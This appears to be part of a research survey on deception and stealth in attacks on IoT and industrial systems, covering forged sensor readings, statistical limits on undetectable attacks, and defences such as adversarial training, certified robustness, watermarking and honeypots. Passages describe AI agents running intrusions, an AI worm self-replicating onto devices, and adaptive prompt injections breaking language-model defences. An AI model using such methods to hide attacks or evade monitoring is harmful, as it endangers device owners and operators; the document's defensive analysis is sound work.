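Operators of industrial equipment usually see it only through sensors and software, so an attacker who controls these can show the operators false readings. The best-known example is Stuxnet, a worm that security researchers discovered in 2010. It damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz by interfering with the controllers that ran them. Meanwhile, it replayed readings recorded during normal operation, so the operators saw nothing wrong.

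Stuxnet contained no AI, and its developers needed detailed knowledge of the plant. An operator could also notice a recording, because it repeats itself exactly, which real sensors don't do, and doesn't react when the operator changes a setting. A model trained on a plant's data could generate readings that vary naturally and respond to the operator. That would make a convincing forgery easier to produce and remove some of the signs that reveal a recording, but none of the known AI-assisted attacks described above used this method.

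However convincing the forged readings on the screen are, an operator can still compare them with something that doesn't pass through the infected controller, such as a separate gauge, the electricity meter, the sound of the machine or the number of parts that have broken this month.

Attackers can also mislead the owner of an ordinary device. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group described PROMPTSPY, Android malware that puts an invisible layer over its uninstall button. The layer catches the owner's taps, so the button seems broken, though the owner might wonder why only that button doesn't respond. PROMPTSPY uses a Gemini model to work out where to tap when it operates the device, but the invisible layer is an ordinary trick that works without a model.

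### Attacks that look like maintenance

An attacker with a valid password can log in to a gateway, change a setting and install an update using the same tools as its technician. Security researchers call this "living off the land". According to *Cutting the Fuse* (2025), software that ranks alerts by how unusual they are often handles such attacks badly, because legitimate commands look statistically normal.

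Human operators also have difficulty telling attacks from legitimate activity. In *99% False Positives* (2022), Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic surveyed and interviewed staff of security operations centres, who attributed most of their "false positives" to real events with a legitimate explanation. For example, an analyst who sees a remote login to a building's heating controller at night may have seen 50 like it, all by the same contractor. In one of the cases Moosmann and colleagues used, an internal machine was scanning the network. The case was trivial for anyone who looked up the machine and found it was the company's own vulnerability scanner, but without that information it looked like a real problem.

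This kind of deception takes much less work with AI. To imitate a contractor, an attacker has to learn which tools the contractor uses, at what hours and on which devices. That used to take a patient person for each victim, but an agent could do it for hundreds by reading the manuals, logs and emails on hacked networks. In the cloud attack that Help Net Security described, the agents already worked from the victim's own addresses.

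An alert may contain nothing suspicious, so the operator has to check it against a record that the attacker can't easily change. If the activity looks like maintenance, for example, the operator can check that the visit was booked and phone the contractor to confirm that he was working that night. These checks are slow, and a team with a thousand alerts a day can't phone someone about each of them.

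### Malware padded with harmless code

Investigators may read a suspicious program's code to find out what it does. Attackers have long added useless code to slow them down, and language models can now write large amounts of sensible-looking filler. Google Threat Intelligence Group found such filler in CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM, two malware families that suspected Russian groups have used against Ukrainian organisations.

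LONGSTREAM is built to download other malware, but much of its code is unrelated to that purpose and looks like ordinary administration. For example, it checks 32 times whether the computer is on daylight-saving time. CANFAIL's padding is easier to spot because the model left comments that mark certain blocks of code as unused. Google's researchers think the attackers probably asked for filler and the model labelled it as such. TuxBot's developer made a similar mistake by leaving the model's working notes in the files.

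AI has changed only how much work it takes to write believable junk code. Random junk is easy to recognise, and a person would have needed days to write thousands of believable lines. A careful reader can still look for repetition and for code whose results the program never uses. Comments like CANFAIL's would rarely survive in IoT malware, because attackers usually distribute it in compiled form.

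Padding malware with harmless code also does not hide what the malware does. If an infected camera contacts an unfamiliar server or floods a website, the traffic looks the same with or without the padding. This kind of deception therefore works mainly against specialists who examine malware, and much less against operators who watch the network.

### Too fast to stop or too slow to notice

Sometimes the operator reads an alert correctly, but too late. Yang and colleagues reconstructed an attack from November 2021 in which an intruder connected to a misconfigured database server at 3:42 in the morning. By 3:44, the intruder had downloaded three files to it, at least one of which was malicious. The server then began scanning and attacking other machines. The attack caused about 1,100 alerts, nearly all of them after the break-in had succeeded.

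The study doesn't mention AI in that attack, and Mirai also spread faster than anyone could respond. But Mirai couldn't adapt, and human attackers usually had to stop and think when something unexpected happened, which gave defenders time. An AI agent shortens that pause. The VEXAIoT agents completed all ten of their attacks on a practice router in less time than the analysts in *SherAgent* needed for a single alert. This comes closest to a new kind of threat, because defenders can no longer count on an adaptable attacker being slow.

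Speed does make an attack easier to recognise. An operator who sees a burst of activity like the one ARTEX left in the cloud logs can be fairly sure that a program caused it, though the program may be legitimate. The operator can then look for other devices the program reached. But the network has to block the attack automatically to stop it in time.

Operators can also miss an attack that grows slowly. Suppose a hijacked camera sends 1% more data each day than the day before. Its traffic doubles in 70 days, but an analyst who compares today with yesterday sees almost no change. An anomaly detector may miss the attack too, because an attacker can gradually train it to accept illegitimate activity as normal, as Axelsson pointed out.

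A simple timer can make malware wait for weeks without AI. An AI agent could also judge when to pause, for instance whenever a technician logs in, and it could do so on many devices at once without anyone paying a person to watch them. Current agents may not be reliable enough for this, since even the Gemini botnet's agent lost track of a task in one long session.

To notice a slow attack, an operator has to compare the camera's current traffic with its traffic from several months earlier, or with that of an identical camera at another site. An urgent alarm seldom prompts these comparisons, so somebody has to set aside time for them. In Crowley's survey, 63% of respondents said that evidence from such proactive searches triggers a response from their team. An alert that recurs day after day is another warning sign. According to *SherAgent*, it can mean that an earlier investigation misidentified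 how the attacker got in or failed to shut the attacker out.

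## How much harm can an attack do while it stays hidden?

An analyst who compares a camera's traffic with last year's can find slow growth that a daily comparison misses. No comparison would reveal an attack that left the data exactly as they normally are. Researchers can use statistics to work out when such an attack is possible and how much damage it could do. Most of the research concerns control systems, such as those in pumps, vehicles and power grids, where sensors send readings to a controller, which issues commands.

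### Two explanations for the same data

A detector must classify the network as operating normally or under attack. A detector that ignores the data and raises an alarm at random 1% of the time flags 1% of attacks and 1% of harmless events. A detector is therefore useful only if its detection rate is higher than its false-alarm rate.

The Neyman-Pearson lemma, a basic result in statistics, identifies the test that catches the most attacks for a given false-alarm rate. The detector divides the probability of the observed data during an attack by their probability in normal operation, and raises an alarm if the ratio exceeds a threshold. The choice of threshold sets the false-alarm rate. Neither a neural network nor an experienced analyst can catch more attacks from the same data at the same false-alarm rate.

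A real defender can rarely run the Neyman-Pearson test, because it requires knowing what data the attack would produce. But no detector that sees the same data can outperform it, so an attack that defeats this test defeats all such detectors. An evasion attack, by contrast, exploits the mistakes of one trained detector.

### When every detector fails

Researchers measure how far an attack changes the data with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

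D(Q‖P) = ∫ q(x) log (q(x) / p(x)) dx

Here q(x) is the probability density of the data x during the attack, and p(x) is its density in normal operation. The fraction is the ratio from the Neyman-Pearson test, so the divergence is the average evidence the attack leaves in the data. It is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise.

*Data-Injection Attacks in Stochastic Control Systems* (Bai, Pasqualetti and Gupta, 2017) proves that an attack is strictly undetectable exactly when this divergence is zero at all times. Strictly undetectable means no detector's detection rate ever exceeds its false-alarm rate. *Attacks on Perception-Based Control Systems* (Khazraei, Pfister and Pajic, 2022) gives a short proof of a similar theorem. For any detector, the share of attacks missed plus the false-alarm rate is at least 1 minus the distance between the two distributions. If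 the distance is zero, the two error rates add up to at least 1, which is no better than guessing.

So an attack can be too subtle for any detector, human or AI, that is limited to the same data, but a detector with other data may still find it. Processing data can never increase the divergence, a rule that Khazraei and colleagues also use. When a gateway reduces a flow to 13 features, it may remove the only evidence of an attack, making the attack undetectable from the features even though it is obvious in the packets. An additional measurement can increase the divergence but never reduce it.

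### A sensor that is slightly wrong

Few attackers can match normal data exactly, so in practice it matters more how long a small difference stays hidden. Suppose a temperature sensor's random errors follow a Gaussian distribution (the bell curve), and an attacker adds one tenth of the errors' standard deviation to every reading. In a single reading, the random error hides the change almost completely.

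The best test in this case is very simple: average the readings and raise an alarm if the average is too high. Averaging n readings reduces the noise by a factor of √n, while the attacker's shift stays the same. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the detection rate is Φ(0.1√n − 2.33), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z:

| Readings | Detection rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3% |
| 10 | 2% |
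| 100 | 9% |
| 1,000 | 80% |
| 10,000 | almost 100% |

If the defender doesn't know whether the attacker would raise or lower the readings, the test has to look for both. The detection rate is then about 6% after 100 readings and 72% after 1,000.

A sensor that reports once a minute takes about 17 hours to produce 1,000 readings. If the defender repeats the test on each new batch of 1,000, a single sensor will cause a false alarm about every ten weeks, so a site with 500 sensors will have about seven false alarms a day. The defender could reduce false alarms by waiting for more readings, but the attack would then stay hidden for longer.

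### Two meanings of "stealthy"

In the sensor example, each reading adds 0.005 to the divergence, which reaches 0.5 after 100 readings and 5 after 1,000. Researchers disagree about whether an attack that leaves evidence at such a slow, steady rate should count as stealthy.

Bai and colleagues say an attack can stay hidden indefinitely. They call an attack ε-stealthy (epsilon-stealthy) if, for every detector that reliably catches it, the false-alarm rate falls no faster than exponentially at rate ε as data accumulate. In practice, this limits the average divergence per reading. The shifted sensor meets this definition forever with ε = 0.005, even though the best test is almost certain to detect it after 10,000 readings.

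Khazraei and colleagues use the same term for a stricter condition, in which no detector's detection rate may exceed its false-alarm rate by more than ε, however long it runs. With ε = 0.1, or ten percentage points, the shifted sensor meets this condition for only six readings. To meet it indefinitely, an attacker has to make the difference from normal data shrink toward zero, so that the total evidence stays small.

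Patil, Morgenstein and colleagues (2025) caution in *Path Integral Methods for Synthesizing and Preventing Stealthy Attacks* that the divergence can also mislead over short periods. Suppose an attack replaces one reading in 1,000, at random, with a value that the sensor never produces normally. The divergence is infinite, because seeing that value would prove the attack, but a defender who sees only ten readings has about a 1% chance of catching it. So although a small total divergence guarantees that an attack is hard to detect over any period, an attack with a large one may still go undetected for a while.

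### Limited harm if the sensors are honest

Bai and colleagues calculated how much damage an attacker can do at a given level of stealth. In their model, the attacker replaces the commands that a controller sends to a machine but can't alter the sensor readings that come back. The controller predicts each reading and compares it with the real one. The attack shows up as a change in the distribution of these prediction errors, or as errors that are partly predictable from earlier ones.

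With one sensor, the attack can multiply the variance of the prediction errors by at most δ, where:

δ − 1 − log δ = 2ε

This gives the following limits:

| Evidence per reading (ε) | Largest increase in variance |
|---|---|
| 0 | none |
| 0.0005 | 5% |
| 0.005 | 15% |
| 0.05 | 52% |
| 0.5 | 215% |

The first row shows that a strictly undetectable attacker can't do any harm in this model. In the other rows, however, an attacker who leaves a tenth as much evidence can still do about a third as much harm. A 15% increase would hardly matter in a room thermostat, but it might in a machine that already runs close to its safety limit.

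In some systems, the commands can steer every measured quantity independently. An attacker can then reach the limit exactly, and the only information they need about the system's current operation is the normal commands. Also knowing the machine's internal state doesn't increase the possible harm. In other systems, the limit still holds, but an attacker may not be able to reach it.

The model defines harm only by the quantities that the sensors measure. Suppose two valves feed one pipe and a meter measures the total flow. An attacker who opens one valve and closes the other by the same amount does no harm under this definition, even if a tank behind one of the valves runs dry.

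### Unlimited harm if the attacker controls them

The limit disappears if the attacker can falsify the sensor readings and the machine is naturally unstable, meaning a small deviation grows unless the controller keeps correcting it. *Resiliency of Nonlinear Control Systems to Stealthy Sensor Attacks* (Khazraei and Pajic, 2022) proves that an attacker who controls all the sensors can push such a machine as far as they like from its safe state. The attack can be as close to undetectable as the attacker wants, provided the controller normally keeps the machine stable.

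In one simulation, a motor balances a rod upright, like a broom on a hand. The attacker sends the controller readings from an imaginary rod that starts at a slightly different angle from the real one. The controller balances the imaginary rod, but its corrections are slightly wrong for the real rod, which leans further until it falls. Throughout, the signal the detector monitors looks the same as before the attack.

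A smaller initial difference is harder to detect but takes longer to do damage. With the dimensions in the simulation, though, the real rod's deviation at first grows about tenfold every 0.64 seconds, so starting with a tenth of the difference delays the fall by only about 0.64 seconds but lowers the upper limit on the evidence by a factor of 100.

This attack doesn't work on a heated room, which is naturally stable. If the attacker sends readings from an imaginary room that behaves normally, the thermostat responds with normal commands, and the real room returns to its normal temperature. To damage a stable machine without being detected, the attacker would also have to change the commands, as Stuxnet crudely did. According to Khazraei and Pajic, earlier research showed that a more refined version is possible if the attacker knows the machine's behaviour perfectly.

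Khazraei and colleagues extended the theory to systems that steer by camera, such as a car keeping to its lane. The attacker shifts the images so the car seems to be in a different position, and may have to falsify other sensors as well. They found that correcting errors faster, which is normally good control engineering, can make a system more vulnerable to hidden attacks. Fast correction quickly removes the initial difference between the false data and normal data, so less evidence of the attack builds up.

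Noise helps the attacker in all these cases. Khazraei and Pajic point out that without noise, a detector could in theory notice any change to the readings, however small.

### Why a botnet can't be both fast and quiet

These theorems concern machines with controllers, but the sensor calculation also works for network traffic. Suppose a hijacked camera normally sends 2 megabits per second, and its one-minute averages have a standard deviation of 0.2 megabits per second (invented figures). If the attacker adds 20 kilobits per second, a tenth of the standard deviation, the detection rates in the sensor table apply, with one reading a minute.

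A botnet the size of Kimwolf, with 1.8 million devices, could send a target 36 gigabits per second if each device added 20 kilobits per second. That would overwhelm many websites. A defender watching one camera would have only a 9% chance of noticing the added traffic within 100 minutes. To match the flood of 623 gigabits per second that hit Brian Krebs's website in 2016, each device would have to add about 350 kilobits per second, and the best test would then detect 94% of the devices within five minutes. Either way, the flood would be visible at the target, so the attacker could hide only where it comes from.

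A spy needs to move much less data. At 20 kilobits per second, these transfers would take very different lengths of time:

| What the camera sends | Time needed | Chance of detection by then |
|---|---|---|
| A password | less than a second | about 1%, the same as a false alarm |
| One picture of 100 kilobytes | 40 seconds | about 1% |
| An AI model of 5 gigabytes | 23 days | almost 100% |

The table covers only the amount of data, but a detector could also notice an unfamiliar destination. Even so, a stolen picture is much easier to hide than a worm that carries its own model. TechRadar's *AI model ‘self-replication’ is only months away, Anthropic says* reports that Anthropic expects AI worms to either spread slowly or leave signs such as very large transfers and traffic between machines that don't normally communicate.

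Film downloads could hide such a transfer on a television box, but some models are too large even for that. GLM-5.2 takes up more than a terabyte, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*. In Anthropic's test, GLM-5.2 ran on a separate server and installed a much smaller model on the devices. A worm that leaves its main model on a server avoids moving it, but contact with that server leaves a trace.

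Searching for new devices to infect also leaves evidence. Suppose a device normally contacts about 100 new addresses a day, with a standard deviation of 10, and one in 1,000 of the worm's attempts finds a vulnerable device. If the worm adds one contact a day, the best test needs about 1,000 days to reach an 80% detection rate. By then, the device has made 1,000 attempts and infected one other device on average. If the worm adds ten contacts a day, the test needs ten days, by which time the device has made 100 attempts.

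Making ten times as many attempts a day therefore cuts the total number of attempts before detection by a factor of ten. If defenders cleaned every device as soon as they detected the infection, the faster worm would die out. The slower one might survive, but would take years to double in size. Mirai could spread much faster because almost nobody was running any test on the infected devices.

Attacks are also harder to hide on devices that behave predictably. If a camera normally contacts only its maker's server, even one connection to another address would stand out.

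Waiting leaves even less evidence than spying. Malware that sends nothing doesn't change the traffic, so monitoring the traffic can't detect it. It does no harm while it waits, but it can do a great deal afterwards. *Estimating the Impact of Cyber-Attack Strategies for Stochastic Control Systems* (Milošević, Sandberg and Johansson, 2018) mentions "ambush attacks", in which the attacker prepares in secret and then strikes without necessarily trying to hide. A limit on hidden harm doesn't protect against this, because most of the damage happens when the attack is no longer hidden.

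Their main contribution is a method for estimating the worst damage an attack could do within a fixed time while its divergence stays below a chosen limit. The method gives the probability that a critical quantity, such as a temperature, leaves its safe range. It also covers simple attacks, such as blocking a signal or replaying old readings. They advise operators to begin with short periods and low limits, because the most urgent attacks to prevent are those that do serious damage quickly with little change to the data.

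### What the theory takes for granted

The theorems hold only under their assumptions, some of which favor the defender. The sensor test works because the defender knows exactly what normal readings look like, but a real sensor may drift by more than a tenth of a standard deviation as it ages. The test would then raise an alarm, and no number of readings would let the defender tell whether age or an attacker was responsible. Network traffic is even harder to test this way, because a single firmware update can change what is normal.

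*OT-DETECT* (2026) relaxes this assumption. Its detector requires only that the normal noise lie within a certain distance of a reference distribution, and the average delay before an alarm still has an upper limit. It also makes no assumption about the attacker's strategy. However, an attacker can probably hide any change small enough to fall within that distance.

The theorems also apply only to the measurements the detector tests. If it reads the temperature sensor but not the electricity meter, an attack proven undetectable to it could still show up in the electricity bill. Defenders can combine measurements from several devices. If an attacker shifts 100 independent sensors in the same direction by a tenth of a standard deviation, ten readings from each give defenders as much evidence of the shift as 1,000 readings from one.

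Attackers may avoid such a common pattern. In *Decentralized Stealth Attacks on Cyber-Physical Systems*, Ye, Esnaola and colleagues (2025) studied several attackers who each alter a single measurement without communicating with one another. Each adds random noise chosen to disrupt the operator's picture of the system while keeping the divergence low. The analysis, which Ye and colleagues tested on standard power grid models, shows that such attackers don't have to coordinate, but it assumes that the measurements are Gaussian and that the attackers know their statistics.

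Most of these studies assume that the attacker knows a great deal. Khazraei and colleagues assume that the attacker knows how the machine works and has enough computing power to plan ahead, without assuming knowledge of the exact noise. They defend these assumptions as a way to find the worst case. The assumptions are sensible for someone designing a power station, but they make the results a poor guide to what an ordinary criminal could do to an unfamiliar factory.

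AI could make this knowledge easier to obtain. Patil and colleagues showed that an attacker with a good simulator of the machine can calculate a stealthy attack in real time without writing down the machine's equations. Such a simulator could be a neural network trained on the machine's behaviour. *Illusory Attacks* (2022) studied programs that learn to attack a decision-making system by altering what it observes. It concluded that such attacks can be hard or even impossible to detect, and considered human observers as well as trained detectors.

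None of the laboratory tests of AI agents described earlier involved building such a simulator from a victim's own data. The simulator would also have to be very accurate. If an error in it shifted the false readings by a tenth of a standard deviation, then, as in the sensor example, the best test would have a 93% chance of detecting the shift within a day at one reading a minute.

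## Which detection methods hold up against an attacker that adapts?

A defence that catches today's attacks may fail once attackers learn how it works. Researchers therefore have to test it against an adaptive attacker, who knows the method and changes the attack in response. Few studies of intrusion detection do this. Most collect a set of attacks, add the defence and count how many of those attacks still get through.

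### Why tests with fixed attacks overstate protection

Let s(a) be the share of attempts in which attack a gets past a detector. An attacker with a free choice will use the best attack available, so the number that matters is:

worst-case evasion rate = max s(a), over every attack a that works in practice

A test with eight fixed attacks measures the highest s(a) among those eight. If all eight are possible on a real network, the true worst case is at least that bad and may be much worse.

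The best recent evidence of this gap concerns AI agents. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in text the agent will read, such as a web page. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) first tested defences with fixed injections, then with attacks that revised the injection based on what the agent did. Several of the defences that had looked strongest against fixed injections let through up to 50% of the adaptive ones. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports fully or substantially breaking 12 well-known language-model defences with methods that included human attackers. It adds that researchers who test with stronger attacks usually reuse a general one from earlier work without adapting it to the defence.

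These rates don't apply directly to an IoT network, because the adaptive attackers targeting AI agents could see the result of every attempt, which an IDS doesn't reveal. A fair test of an IDS would let the attacker study the method and practise on a copy, as a criminal could by buying the product, but would limit what it learns from the live network. Hardly any of the detection rates below come from such a test, so they are best read as upper limits.

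### Adversarial training

Adding disguised attacks to a detector's training data means, in its full form, solving two problems together:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ in S of J(θ, x + δ, y) ]

θ stands for the detector's internal settings, x for a flow's features, y for the correct label, J for the detector's error and S for the set of changes the attacker may make. The attacker chooses the change that most increases the error under the current settings (the inner maximum), and the developer chooses the settings that make this worst-case error as small as possible (the outer minimum).

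Finding the best disguise exactly is rarely practical for a large model, so developers approximate it with an attack such as PGD or add flows they altered in advance to the training data. The detector learns to resist those disguises, and an adaptive attacker looks for others. Training takes a lot of computation, since a ten-step attack adds ten gradient calculations for every example, but the finished detector runs as fast as an ordinary one, which suits a small gateway.

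Alatawi (2026), in *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS*, tested eight evasion methods on a dataset that combines traffic from ordinary and IoT networks. Adversarial training cut the average evasion rate from 56% to 25%, although the study's abstract gives a starting rate of 41%. The benefit varied widely by method. After the training, 5% of PGD attacks still evaded detection, compared with 44% of attacks using a method that estimates the gradient by querying a model. These attacks still got through even though the detectors had trained on examples of all eight methods.

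Adversarial training can also damage what the detector had already learned. Ahsan and Liu retrained four detectors to recognise the harmless but altered messages that had caused so many false alarms. Every version then classified these messages correctly, even when the developers had added only five altered messages for every 100 originals. With ten per 100, one detector's ability to identify particular attacks changed like this:

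| Attack | Correctly identified before | Correctly identified after |
|---|---|---|
| Port scanning | 51% | 0% |
| SQL injection (smuggling commands into a database) | 92% | 19% |
| Password guessing | 14% | 89% |

The detector still raised alerts for these attacks, but it labelled nearly all port scans as a type of DDoS attack and most SQL injections as password guessing. An analyst who receives a DDoS alert for a port scan may look for the wrong problem, and a gateway that responds automatically may take the wrong action. The detector's overall accuracy fell only from 95% to 94% because most of the test data was harmless traffic.

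Another of the four detectors did far worse, dropping to about 52% accuracy after retraining. Harmless traffic made up 71% of the first detector's test data. If this detector was tested on the same mix, a program that labeled everything harmless would have been 71% accurate.

### Ensembles

An ensemble combines the outputs of several models, so that if an attacker disguises an attack to evade one model, the others may still detect it. The gain depends on whether the models make different mistakes. Suppose nine models each miss 30% of disguised attacks, and the majority decides. The ensemble misses about 10% if their mistakes are independent, but still misses 30% if they all miss the same attacks. In that case, the extra eight models use memory and processor time without improving detection.

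Alatawi's results are closer to the second case. Ensembles of ordinary models missed between 52% and 60% of the disguised attacks, about the same as the average single model. Against PGD, they missed 98%. The likely reason is that all the models had learned from the same data, so attacks that fooled one transferred to the others.

An ensemble of adversarially trained models did much better and missed only 3%. It caught every disguised flow from seven of the eight attack methods and missed 27% of those from the eighth. But the test was easy, because the disguised flows in training and testing came from the same eight methods, and Alatawi had built all the attacks to fool one unprotected neural network, not the ensemble.

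The ensemble may have learned to recognise the attack software. Alatawi altered scaled feature values rather than packets, so some disguised flows could have contained impossible values, such as a fraction of a packet. A separate classifier was 97% accurate at identifying which of the eight methods had produced a flow, so the methods left distinctive marks. An attacker who sends real packets, or who writes a new tool, might leave none of these marks.

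*Enhancing Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Soltani, Nejadshamsi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with two layers of models. Each flow first goes through seven classifiers and a model that weighs their outputs. If this layer classifies the flow as harmless, an autoencoder checks it again. The researchers also tested the system on attacks disguised by a method that wasn't used in training, which is a stricter test than Alatawi's but still a fixed one.

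The layered system was tested on two network datasets, neither specific to IoT. On the older one, it had the best combined score for precision and detection under attack. On the newer one, a single k-nearest-neighbours model without adversarial training beat it, by 82.0 to 79.8 against one attack method and by 83.0 to 78.1 against the other.

The second layer also raises false alarms. Soltani and colleagues set its error threshold so that 95% of the flows in a validation set fell below it. If those flows were harmless, the autoencoder alone would flag about 5% of harmless traffic, or about 50,000 flows a day on a network that carries a million harmless flows a day.

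### A second detector for disguised traffic

Instead of changing the IDS, defenders can put a filter in front of it that looks only for signs of disguise. Debicha and colleagues built one from 13 small detectors, each of which examines a single feature. A detector that performed well in earlier tests gets more weight in the final decision. The table gives the IDS's average detection rate for disguised attacks, using the better of two ways of combining the 13 results:

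| Defender's model | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| k-nearest neighbours | 49% | 68% |
| Random forest | 53% | 70% |
| Decision tree | 52% | 63% |
| XGBoost | 64% | 74% |

The filter recovers between 10 and 19 percentage points, but at least a quarter of the disguised attacks still get through. Classification takes about 2.3 times as long. Debicha and colleagues consider this acceptable for real-time use, though they don't report a test on a small gateway.

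Part of the weakness probably comes from examining features one at a time. The attack never changes five of the 13 features, so the detectors assigned to them can't detect the disguise. None of the 13 detectors can detect an unusual combination of normal values, such as a duration and a packet count that rarely occur together. With the other way of combining results, the decision tree's detection rate against one substitute fell from 50% to 39%, which is hard to explain because a filter in front of an unchanged IDS should only be able to add alerts.

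Debicha and colleagues trained and tested the filter on disguises made by the same method. An adaptive attacker already trains a copy of the IDS and could also train a copy of the filter, then keep only the disguises that fool both. The attacker would have fewer disguises to choose from, so the filter would probably still help a little.

Bunzel and Siwakoti report much better figures for two detectors aimed at PANDA, the attack that changes only the time between packets. The first relies on an autoencoder, which reconstructs PANDA's altered timing badly. It raises an alert when the timing data accounts for at least 16% of the total reconstruction error. It missed 111 of 39,058 disguised samples and wrongly flagged two of 39,058 unaltered ones. On a smart light bulb, though, it caught only 28% of disguised port scans and 24% of another kind of scan.

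This detector worked on data in memory, where PANDA's disguise was still intact; saving the data undid it. The second examined saved packets and caught 98.6% of the altered samples, but the main IDS would have flagged many of those anyway.

Both detectors depend on the defender knowing where PANDA makes its changes. Bunzel and Siwakoti assume the attacker doesn't know about the detectors, and acknowledge that one who altered other fields and kept the timing normal might evade them.

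### What a certificate guarantees

None of the methods so far rules out a cleverer attack. Certified robustness does so for a limited set of changes to the input, by proving mathematically that none of them alters the detector's output. The proof also holds against adaptive attackers, because it doesn't depend on how they find the change.

The usual technique, randomised smoothing, became practical for large models with *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), which applied it to photographs. The detector makes many copies of an input, adds random noise to each and takes the most common verdict. A small deliberate change makes little difference among so much noise. If the winning verdict has a probability of at least p, it holds for every change up to this size:

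R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on the standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left. With σ = 0.25 and p = 90%, R is 0.25 × 1.28, or 0.32.

Li (2026) adapted randomized smoothing to network traffic in *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection*. Li scaled every feature to between 0 and 1 and added noise only to those an attacker can set directly, such as port numbers and the sizes of outgoing packets. The detectors were language models with 8 billion parameters, which read each flow's features as text.

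On an IoT dataset, the first attempt gave a correct verdict guaranteed up to R = 0.05 for only 4% of flows with one model and 10% with the other. When Li doubled the number of noisy examples in the training data, these figures rose to 76% and 69%. They were about 65% for a larger limit, which covers a change of 0.05 in all 27 features that the attacker controls.

The guarantee doesn't cover an attacker who switches even one of the yes-or-no markers in the packet header that the detector uses as features. Switching a marker is a change of 1, but Li's detector estimates p from 200 noisy copies, and even if all 200 agree, R can't exceed about 0.46 at the main noise setting. Li treats this as a strength, because no attacker within the limit can switch a marker, but a real attacker doesn't have to stay within the limit.

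The certificate also leaves out features that the attacker can change only indirectly, such as the overall rate of a flow. Debicha and colleagues' attack changes this kind of feature by making connections last longer. If the detector mistakes a new kind of attack for normal traffic, smoothing may also certify that wrong label.

The method takes too much computation for a small gateway. Each decision takes 220 runs of the model, 20 to find the most likely label and 200 to measure its lead over the others. A million flows a day would require about 2,500 runs a second. A server could check only suspicious flows, but it would then miss a well-disguised attack. Smaller models may be a better choice. On the same IoT data, Li's smoothed version of XGBoost reached 74% at the smaller limit without any special training, close to the better language model.

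### Signals that expose false readings

Operators of industrial equipment can make sensor readings harder to forge by adding a small random signal to the commands, which is called watermarking. For example, if a controller slightly varies a pump's speed in a pattern that only the defender knows, the water flow varies with it. If an attacker replays old readings, as Stuxnet did, those readings won't match the current pattern.

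The defender checks how closely the readings follow the pattern. If the added signal moves each reading by about a tenth of the normal random error, the defender needs about 1,000 readings for an 80% chance of catching a replay, as in the earlier sensor example. With a signal three times as strong, the defender would need about a ninth as many readings, but the signal would disturb the pump more. A small controller can run the calculation.

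An adaptive attacker who can read the commands, including the added signal, can simulate how the pump would react to them. The attack with the imaginary rod would pass this check because the imaginary rod also reacts to every command. Watermarking is therefore strong against recordings but weak against an attacker with an accurate simulator. It helps most when the attacker can reach the sensors but not the commands.

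Dong and Teixeira (2026), in *Stealthy bias injection attack detection based on Kullback-Leibler divergence*, take the attacker's best response into account from the start. They assume that the attacker controls some of the sensors and adds a constant error to each. For every possible setting of the detector, they calculate which attack would leave the least evidence while still doing a given amount of harm. They then look for the setting that makes this hardest attack as visible as possible:

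max over detector settings of [ min over attacks with harm ≥ h of D ]

D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the measure of evidence from the previous section, and h is the amount of harm. At the moment an attack begins, the best choice is the Kalman filter, whichever sensors the attacker controls. This filter is a standard way of predicting readings from noisy data. For later moments, Dong and Teixeira give approximate solutions and demonstrate them on a heating system.

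The method's design includes adaptive evaluation, but only for constant errors and for machines with simple, known behaviour. It doesn't cover an attacker who raises the error gradually. It also can't detect an attack that leaves too little evidence in the measurements, so if even the most visible version of the hardest attack has a D close to zero, the operator needs another sensor.

### Changing the device's configuration

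Moving target defence deliberately changes a device's setup, such as its network addresses, file extensions or system libraries, so that some of what an attacker has learned about the device is no longer correct. The idea dates from 2009. The hard part is choosing a change that disrupts the attack without disrupting the device.

Feng, Huertas Celdrán and colleagues (2023), in *CyberForce*, had the devices learn this choice by trial and error. They infected ten small Raspberry Pi computers, which served as radio sensors on a real IoT platform, with six malware samples, including ransomware. Each device could choose between four changes. After a change, an anomaly detector checked whether the device was behaving normally again, and the learning program received a reward if it was. The devices shared what they had learned by exchanging model parameters, without revealing their data.

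According to Feng and colleagues, CyberForce found the right change for each attack faster than earlier systems that learned in one central place. They also tested it with some participating devices sending false lessons. One way of combining the lessons resisted this better, while another worked better when no device sent false ones. The defence has since extended beyond the devices. Feng and colleagues cite a 2024 system for edge computing that changes model parameters, the network's layout and the choice of algorithm.

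The malware samples didn't react to the changes, but an adaptive attacker could exploit how CyberForce learns. Malware could pause after every change and resume an hour later. The anomaly detector would then report success, and CyberForce would learn to prefer a change that does nothing. An AI agent can also scan the device again, so a new address every day would barely slow down agents as fast as those in VEXAIoT. A Raspberry Pi is also much more powerful than many cameras, whose owners can't change system libraries.

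### Decoy devices

A decoy, or honeypot, avoids the problem of finding rare attacks among millions of harmless flows. Nobody has a normal reason to log in to a fake camera on an internal network, so almost every attempt deserves attention. The main exceptions are the company's own scanners and people who connect by mistake. Decoys can run on a separate computer, where they place no load on the real devices.

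Even a few decoy devices can work well against an attacker who doesn't know which devices are real. If five of the 50 devices on a network are decoys and the attacker tries devices in random order, the chance of reaching a decoy within ten attempts is 69%.

But attackers often check first whether a device is real. To study these checks, Guan, Liu and colleagues (2023, *HoneyIoT*) exposed 16 real cameras, smart plugs and routers to attackers on the internet for about 11 weeks in 2022. Some attackers downloaded the small icon from a device's web page and went ahead only if it belonged to the camera model they wanted. Simple decoys fail these checks because they give the same few replies to everyone.

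HoneyIoT uses the recorded attacks to learn which reply is most likely to keep an attacker interested. It chooses a reply based on the requests so far and receives a reward when the attacker tries to exploit a flaw or upload malware. It updates details such as the date and the sensor values so old replies look current. On the public internet, it passed the attackers' checks and led them to upload malware, and common tools for recognising honeypots didn't expose it.

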